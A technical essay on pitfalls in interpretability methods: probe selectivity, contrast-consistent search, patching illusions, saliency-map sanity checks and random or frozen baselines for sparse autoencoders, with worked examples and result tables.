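Training a probe from scratch doesn't necessarily make it safer than an explainer copied from the target model. With enough labels, a probe can learn a task that the target never performs. If the labels also come from the target, high accuracy may show only that the target's activations predict its outputs.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

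A probe for parts of speech receives the activation vector at one word and chooses among 45 tags, such as noun or verb. If the vector identifies the word, the probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, whether or not the model has learned any grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a *control task*, which gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it occurs. The target model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

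They probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. The largest probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on those tags but 21.6 points more accurate on the random tags, so its lead on the real tags could easily come from memorisation.

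Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on the result and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on the second layer. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so its probe probably relies more on something the model learned from context. The accuracies alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

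Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of preferring probes that memorise badly. They treat probing as an estimate of how much information the representation $R$ contains about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing $R$, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss in predicting the tag. Every probe gives a lower bound on the information $R$ carries about the tag, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however large that probe is. For English, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The probe reduced it to 0.23 bits with vectors from BERT, an early transformer, and to 0.39 bits with word vectors that ignore context. BERT's advantage was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

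Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that if every sentence produces different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, because a powerful enough probe could recover the sentence and analyse it. This is a problem for probing, and it also applies to an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. They accept that the useful question may be how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't define ease of extraction.

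*Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging a probe by its accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher can easily game either one alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead evaluates probes by the length of a description of the labels, and its probes don't need tuning for selectivity.

Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether the probe does all the learning when the labels are random. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe memorised the real tags.

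### Encoded but not used

Even a selective probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe of the network trained on that set still separated past from present tense in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe of a network trained on the same number of ordinary examples reached 82.9%.

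Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. When the team started from random vectors and trained on the full dataset, accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. It stayed above 50% and was about the same whether or not the training data varied in tense. In a synthetic task, a probe could detect a letter that the team had inserted at random and that was irrelevant to the answer. Ravichander and colleagues object to treating a probe's success as evidence of how the model does its task. They don't conclude that probes are useless, since a later system might use information that this one ignores.

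A more direct test removes the information and checks whether the model gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no new classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 61.9% without coarse part-of-speech information, but only to 89.7% when they removed equally many random directions. A probe was 85.1% accurate at identifying where phrases begin, but removing that information left word prediction unchanged.

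The deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), was not precise enough for some properties. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. *Mean projection* removes one direction per label, which runs from the average activation of the other labels to the average for that label. LEACE is similar but provably leaves no linear information about the label. The table shows BERT's accuracy after removing syntactic dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role.

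| Method | Projections | Labels removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| INLP, repeated | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

In the repeated INLP test, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the 87-point drop is not evidence that BERT uses these labels. Mean projection and LEACE do provide such evidence, but the effect is only 7 to 15 points. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the true labels again and retrained, accuracy rose to 96.8% after mean projection and to 87.1% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had also destroyed much other information.

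Even a precise removal method can remove the wrong features if they correlate with the label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe gave weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour the relevant ones. Removing a concept gives better evidence than probe accuracy of whether the model uses it, but the model may be using one of the correlated features instead.

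### Labels from the model's own answers

All these experiments used labels from outside the target model. But predicting the model's answer or confidence requires labels from the model.

At the last layer, such a probe can't fail. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation vector $h$ (after any rescaling) by a learned vector $u$ for that token, so

$$\text{score}(\text{yes}) - \text{score}(\text{no}) = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

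A linear probe with the weights $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$ predicts with 100% accuracy which of the two answers the model scores higher. The probe needs no training and works for any network of this design, including a random one. It could fail at earlier layers or before the end of the question, so high accuracy there shows how early the answer becomes predictable.

A probe trained on a model's answers learns to predict those answers, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a probe predicts its answers perfectly. The probe then scores 90% as a truth detector, which looks good, but it is wrong on every question the model gets wrong. The probe also doesn't explain why the model gives an answer. It may, for example, rely on the topic of the question if the model tends to say yes about some topics and no about others.

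Confidence probes have the same limits. *Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. A researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If eight of ten answers are "Paris" and two are "Lyon", the entropy is about 0.50. Ten identical answers give zero, even if all ten repeat the same misconception.

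*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict whether this entropy is high or low from a single pass through the model. The probes worked even before the model had generated any of its answer, so they need much less compute than sampling. They also predicted hallucinations on unseen tasks better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, though they did worse on the tasks used for training. The comparison with hallucinations isn't circular, because the entropy labels are computed without checking which answers are correct. The result supports using uncertainty as a warning sign, but not treating low uncertainty as proof that an answer is right.

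*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies such labels to a model that searches the web before answering, and correctly describes them as a measure of the model's behaviour. If a search returns a convincing false page, the model may repeat the falsehood in every sample, and a perfect probe will then predict low uncertainty.

Labels can also come from intervening on the target model. *Patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labelled activations from a model's written reasoning by whether patching them succeeded, then trained probes to predict those labels. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position.

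The paper therefore adapted the control task to its labels. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise positions. A second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control. The average margin was 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B as the target and 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B. Position therefore can't explain these margins, although a feature that varies among activations at the same position still could.

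### Consistency instead of labels

If neither people nor the model's answers can supply labels for what a model knows, perhaps logic can. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which starts from pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" texts and of the "No" texts, it trains a probe to give the two members of each pair probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

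$$\mathcal{L} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, consistency, favours probabilities that add up to one, as those of a statement and its negation should. The second, confidence, penalises assigning 0.5 to both. The paper argued that few features of a language model besides truth would satisfy such a condition.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it can output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the others. The two outputs then always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. The consistency condition only requires opposite answers within a pair and doesn't determine which member should be true.

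The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, prompts about film reviews with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random. The CCS probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead separated the two words perfectly. In another test, each prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

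These prompts were artificial, and an instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when Alice's opinion was stated much more emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probe might only have detected whether the answer repeated Alice's word. But whether it detected her opinion or just the repeated word, the result refutes the claim that consistency singles out the model's knowledge. They expect more elaborate consistency conditions to fail too, because a model that can simulate other people's beliefs may represent those beliefs as consistently as its own.

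CCS nevertheless gets high accuracy on many ordinary datasets. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, investigated why by removing one loss term at a time for Llama-2-7B. On statements about cities, the full method scored 99%, the confidence term alone 98%, and the consistency term alone 70%. The consistency term, which is based on the logic of truth, therefore contributed little. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot, and the builder's choice of contrasting pairs often makes truth one of them.

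Schouten and Bloem propose looking for directions in which the sum of a pair's activations varies little relative to the activations themselves. They can solve this exactly, so their result doesn't depend on random starting weights as CCS's does. That dependence was large on some datasets, and on one of them CCS's accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. The exact solution can also show that a dataset contains more than one contrasting feature. But agreement with Alice also flips between the members of a pair, so the new criterion doesn't determine which contrasting feature is truth.

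### Searching for a subspace

Patching seems safer than reading a label, because it changes what the model does. A researcher can patch only the component along a direction $v$ of length 1, taking it from a source input $s$ and putting it into the run on a base input $b$:

$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, v$$

A trained search chooses $v$ so that the model answers as if the base input had the source's property. This effect makes $v$ appear to be where the model stores that property, but it can't establish that the model normally uses $v$, because the search selected $v$ to produce it.

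*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described how the search can create an illusion. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. The model gets its answer another way. Patching either entry alone doesn't change the output.

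Suppose we now patch along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a positive review, $(1,0)$, into a negative one, $(-1,0)$. The difference is $(2,0)$ and its component along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(1,1)$ and the result is $(0,1)$. The second entry has changed, and the answer moves towards "positive", although neither entry contributed to the original answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise attributes these illusions to patches that activate an alternate pathway. Testing on new reviews wouldn't expose the problem, because the patch works on them too.

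A better check splits $v$ into a part that later layers use and a part they don't, then patches only the part they use. In the example, that part is the second entry, and patching it alone has no effect.

In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches. Part of this objection applies generally. If the next layer ignores half of the dimensions, a typical direction has about half of its squared length in those dimensions, so finding a component there is unremarkable. Losing the whole effect after removing that component is a stronger warning of an illusion, but it still depends on which other pathways the researcher has considered.

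### A flexible map can fit any algorithm

In some searches, the researcher tries to match a network with a whole algorithm. They choose an intermediate variable in the algorithm and train an invertible map $\phi$ that separates an activation into a value for this variable and everything else. They then replace the variable's value for one input with its value for another and use $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into an activation. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is how often the network's output then matches the algorithm's output after the same change.

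Suppose a network receives three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs whether an odd number of them are 1. The answer is $a \oplus b \oplus c$, where $\oplus$ is addition that ignores carries ($1 \oplus 1 = 0$). One algorithm computes $a \oplus b$ first, and another computes $b \oplus c$ first. The layer under study only holds a copy of the input and has computed neither.

The map $\phi(a,b,c) = (a \oplus b,\; b,\; c)$ nevertheless makes the first algorithm fit perfectly. If we replace $a \oplus b$ with a new value $v$, the inverse map sets $a$ to $v \oplus b$, and the network outputs $v \oplus b \oplus b \oplus c = v \oplus c$, as the algorithm would. The map $(b \oplus c,\; a,\; c)$ makes the second algorithm fit just as well. In both cases the map itself computes the first XOR, but the score is read as evidence that the network computes it.

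*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network can be matched with any algorithm for its task if the map between them is unrestricted. The proof assumes that different inputs keep different activations at every layer, so that each input can be identified from its activations. It also assumes that the later layers can produce every answer from some activation, that the network's layers can be lined up with the algorithm's steps, and that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs when nobody intervenes.

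A random network usually fails the last condition, but experiments showed that flexible maps can fit even random language models that can't do the task. This is possible because the score depends on the model's outputs after an intervention, in which the map determines the activation that later layers receive.

Requiring $\phi$ to be linear makes failure possible again. In the example, no linear function of $a$ and $b$ is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ, so a linear map can't compute the algorithm's first step as a 0 or 1. But if the variable has two dimensions, a linear map can copy both $a$ and $b$ and pass the test without computing whether they are equal.

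Restricting the search to linear maps means it could miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly. The dispute about probe size involves the same tradeoff, since a more flexible tool is less likely to miss what the model has computed but may compute the variable itself. A linear match is evidence for an algorithm only to the extent that linear encoding is a reasonable assumption, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow without such an assumption.

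### What to report

A short statement gives most of what a reader needs to know about an ordinary probe. For example, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on human-written tags, compared with 71.2% on random tags and 96.3% with an untrained network in place of ELMo's trained layers. A reader can see from these comparisons that word identity explains much of the score. If the probe has hidden layers, the statement should also include their number and size, preferably with results for several sizes.

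If the labels came from the target model, the report should say which output produced them and at what point in the run the probe read the activations. Anyone who offers such a probe as a truth detector should also give its accuracy on questions the model answers wrongly, since a probe can fail on all of them and still have high overall accuracy.

For a trained search, the corresponding details are the type of map, the number of dimensions it may use and the behaviour it was trained to produce. Researchers should also run the same search on a random network. This is the simplest of a range of comparisons that extends to networks with only one layer randomised. But a map that fails on a random network may still fit several algorithms to the trained one. Fitting a rival algorithm with the same kind of map would reveal this, as it does with the three bits.

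## Running the explainer where there is nothing to find

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if an explainer gives the same results for it as for a trained network, those results can't be evidence of anything the trained network learned. This comparison is useful well beyond trained searches. Its best-known version tests *saliency maps*, heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's answer.

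### Saliency maps and random weights

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, using no model and no training data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A saliency map can therefore look right without depending on the model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the model's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or cumulatively from the output layer back to the input, and compares the new maps with the originals. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it fits more than 95% of them. This network has memorised the shuffled labels and does no better than chance on new images. If its map for an image matches the map from a network trained on the true labels, the map shows nothing about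 how images relate to their labels.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the class score with each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of the previous two | Failed |
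| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Depended on the measure |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference | Depended on the measure |

For the last two methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

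For example, suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, with value zero, and the others are equally bright. Gradient × input gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the gradient is. If we make two maps, each with new random noise as the gradient, their rank correlation is about 0.98 when we ignore signs, because both rank the same 20% of pixels highest. With signs, the expected correlation is zero. The shape in the map comes from the image and only the signs come from the model.

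The architecture can also produce a map of an image's edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with a single random 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. A pixel's gradient in this network depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient map shows edges.

### Replies to the saliency test

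Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. An image in a standard digit dataset contains only one digit. A good map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too, so the two maps can be similar even if the method works.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct saliency map differs from the obvious one. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from a certain group of classes. With both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, the trained network's maps covered only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both objects. The evidence consists of example maps, but they are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model.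 Yona and Greenfeld add that if both methods pass, the test may be too weak to choose between them.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) examines the similarity measure and the order of randomisation used in the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers, do poorly on this test. But blurring the regions these two methods ranked highest lowered the classifier's output more than blurring the regions ranked highest by gradient-based methods. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, and blurring produces images unlike the training data. Still, their two explanations for the conflicting results can be checked without relying on the blurring test.

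The first concerns SSIM, a common measure of similarity between images:

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{c + 2\,\bar{A}\,\bar{B}}{c + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{B}^2} \cdot \frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{k + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the averages of the two maps in a small window, Var and Cov are their variances and covariance there, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. If a method returns new random noise every time, the covariance between its maps is about zero, so its similarity score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well.

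The second explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups of the same number of inputs, one with activations ten times as large as the other. By the team's theorem, if the strong group makes a positive contribution, the weak group has about a 3% chance of matching it.

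Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should change only a little. The same applies to a transformer, where randomising one layer replaces only what that layer adds to the running total, and changes the outputs of later layers only as far as they depend on it.

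Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. This seems right, and Yona and Greenfeld's examples show that even a failure needs checking on a second task. Passing the test also shows little. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises from the top, finds low similarity, and takes this to suggest that its maps show what the model sees. But low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which would also be true of a map of noise computed from the weights. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a method for reading concepts from neurons, uses the idea more cautiously. Under its rules, nobody should interpret the readings if either of two null tests fails.

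### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
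- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE using texts that activated them. It then received texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control was close to chance. The usual reconstruction scores for trained and random models were also much closer to each other than to the control's. In the smallest models, the random versions got lower scores than the trained ones.

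These latents still have meaning, because in all versions except the control, the same token always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers keep much of that information. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active on the word "dog", and "the word dog" is a correct description of it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads across tokens. They used the same entropy formula as semantic entropy, but here each share is the fraction of a latent's total activation that falls on one token. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as latents came to cover more varied tokens. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

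A high description score is therefore good evidence that a latent responds to a recognisable pattern, but poor evidence that the pattern came from training. Entropy does separate the two kinds of model, but a latent can also have high entropy because it responds to unrelated words, as the control's latents did.

The scores may be similar partly because random layers preserve sparse structure. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The code $z$ is exactly as sparse as before, and only the dictionary has changed. In toy experiments, random networks with a ReLU even seemed to make some inputs easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

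The comparison doesn't always give this result. In earlier work, description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. One suggested explanation is that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, need not be sparse in the input.

### Freezing part of the explainer

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained target model and removed learning from the SAE instead. They trained three baselines on the same data as ordinary SAEs:

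- **Frozen decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only its threshold and direction are learned.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On the editing benchmark, which tests whether one fact about a city can be changed without altering others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

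The probing and editing figures come from different baselines. This table shows results for one SAE type, BatchTopK, which sets the number of active latents over a whole batch of tokens. The random directions in the table are not weighted toward any part of the activation space.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
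| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen SAE equals it on editing but is six points behind on probing, where guessing would score 0.50. The baseline that does best on probing, a frozen decoder with directions sampled differently, scores 0.692 on that task but only 0.554 on editing.

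An appendix tests the differences for statistical significance, using three training runs per SAE. It compares fully trained SAEs with five frozen variants, for two SAE types at three places across two language models, giving 30 comparisons per score. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. In one comparison, the frozen baseline explained no variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, so it had evidently failed to train. With only three runs per SAE, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs perform equally well.

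The editing results split clearly. Trained SAEs never significantly beat the soft-frozen ones, in six comparisons, but they beat the more strictly frozen ones in 20 of 24. This makes it important to know how random a soft-frozen SAE is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true feature lying within the permitted distance of any starting point is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent doesn't have to reach a feature exactly to learn something about it. Let $r$ be the random starting direction and $f$ a true feature perpendicular to it. The direction

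$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal.

Tightening the constraint supports this reading. The editing score was 0.728, 0.712 and 0.681 at minimum similarities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and 0.562 with fully frozen directions. The first drops are within the variation between runs, but the total drop is not. The editing score seems to rise as training is allowed to change the directions more, then level off. Probing scores show no such trend (0.659, 0.639, 0.637 and 0.669, in the same order), so they reveal little about whether the directions were learned.

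Interpretability scores hardly fall when the decoder is frozen because the test uses only when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and not the latent's direction. The relevant baseline is the frozen encoder, for which only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the trained SAE. The interpretability score can therefore detect random activation patterns, but it can't verify a latent's direction.

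The strong probing scores of frozen encoders need a different explanation. Korznikov and colleagues attribute them to the size of the dictionary, since some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. Unlike the lucky correlations in the first section, these matches can persist on new examples, because the latent carries some information about the concept even though it wasn't trained to. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given concept has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, more than four times the typical value.

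Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. The figures support that conclusion better than the claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. The evidence for learning is the difference between the trained SAE's probing score and that of the best baseline, which is about 0.03. The SAE's score of 0.72 looks strong compared with guessing, but most of it can be achieved without learned latents.

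### High reconstruction with few true features

A synthetic experiment shows why good reconstruction can't establish whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues defined 3,200 features as directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, some features were active thousands of times as often as others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

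The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain much of the data by learning these few and approximating the rest. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

The features in this experiment switch on independently of each other, which features in real models don't. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features. But frozen versions of TopK were also competitive on real activations, so its success on synthetic data doesn't guarantee that it finds the true features of a language model.

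In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the random baselines as a reason not to rely on reconstruction, and measure how often a latent stays active when the text is rephrased. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the average for rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while reconstruction improved. Their score thus detects a fault that does not show up in reconstruction. But it also needs a frozen baseline, because a latent that is always active would get a perfect score.

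### Borrowing the covariance

The frozen decoder also provides a direct test of borrowing. In one version, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions evenly from across the activation space. In the other, they measured the covariance of the target model's activations on 100,000 tokens, drew vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and rescaled them to length 1. The directions in the second version are still random and frozen, but their distribution is a prior borrowed from the target model.

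In the table, the first number in each cell is for evenly drawn directions and the second is for directions drawn from the covariance.

| Target layer and SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12, BatchTopK | 0.430 → 0.570 | 0.669 → 0.692 | 0.562 → 0.554 |
| Gemma, layer 12, JumpReLU | 0.457 → 0.578 | 0.702 → 0.694 | 0.591 → 0.551 |
| Gemma, layer 19, BatchTopK | 0.404 → 0.555 | 0.709 → 0.730 | 0.492 → 0.493 |
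| Gemma, layer 19, JumpReLU | 0.432 → 0.543 | 0.727 → 0.727 | 0.493 → 0.493 |
| Llama, layer 16, BatchTopK | 0.268 → 0.426 | 0.709 → 0.689 | 0.486 → 0.491 |

The sixth pair is missing because its second SAE failed to train. In the other five, explained variance rises by 0.11 to 0.16, while probing and editing results change little, if at all, in either direction.

Explained variance rises because the prior and the score both depend on the activation covariance. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along another. Vectors drawn from that covariance have, on average, nine times as much squared length along the first axis, and explained variance gives that axis nine times the weight. The borrowed directions therefore lie where errors affect the score most, but they don't represent any particular concept better. A builder who reported only reconstruction would conclude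 that the new directions were much closer to the model's features, which the other two scores don't support.

Borrowing structure from the model doesn't always raise the explainer's score, even on a closely related metric. When the team gave the frozen encoder weights drawn from the covariance, explained variance fell in all six cases, in one of them from 0.475 to 0.112. This may be because many latents then respond to the same few strong patterns and leave the rest of the activation undescribed. The same prior can help or hurt depending on where it enters the explainer, so the builder has to measure its effect instead of assuming it.

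### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The position paper recommends comparing every finding with an explicit null model and describes several that remove different amounts of what the target has learned.

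| Null model | What stays the same | What a higher score for the real model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Training produced some of the structure |
| Random layers on trained word vectors | Architecture, inputs and word vectors | The trained layers preserve or add structure better than random ones |
| One block random | All other weights | The finding depends on that block |
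| Partly trained model | Whatever the model had learned by then | The structure became stronger later in training |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The finding depends on individual neurons |
| Shuffled labels | All activations | The activations are related to the labels |

A null model is useful only if it removes the structure that the claim is about. Rotating the activations, for example, can't show that a linear probe is misleading. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, $h$ is the activation vector and $Q$ is the rotation matrix, then $(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$, so a probe with rotated weights makes exactly the same predictions on the rotated activations. Rotation is a good test of the claim that single neurons represent single concepts, because it mixes the neurons.

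To get a p-value, the researcher builds $B$ null models and runs the whole method on each. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real model and $T_b$ the score on null model $b$, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 null models score at least as high as the real one, $\hat{p}$ is $4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty null models are enough to get $\hat{p}$ below 0.05 if none of them reaches the real model's score. Rotations and shuffled labels can reuse stored activations, so the test needn't take much compute even for a large model.

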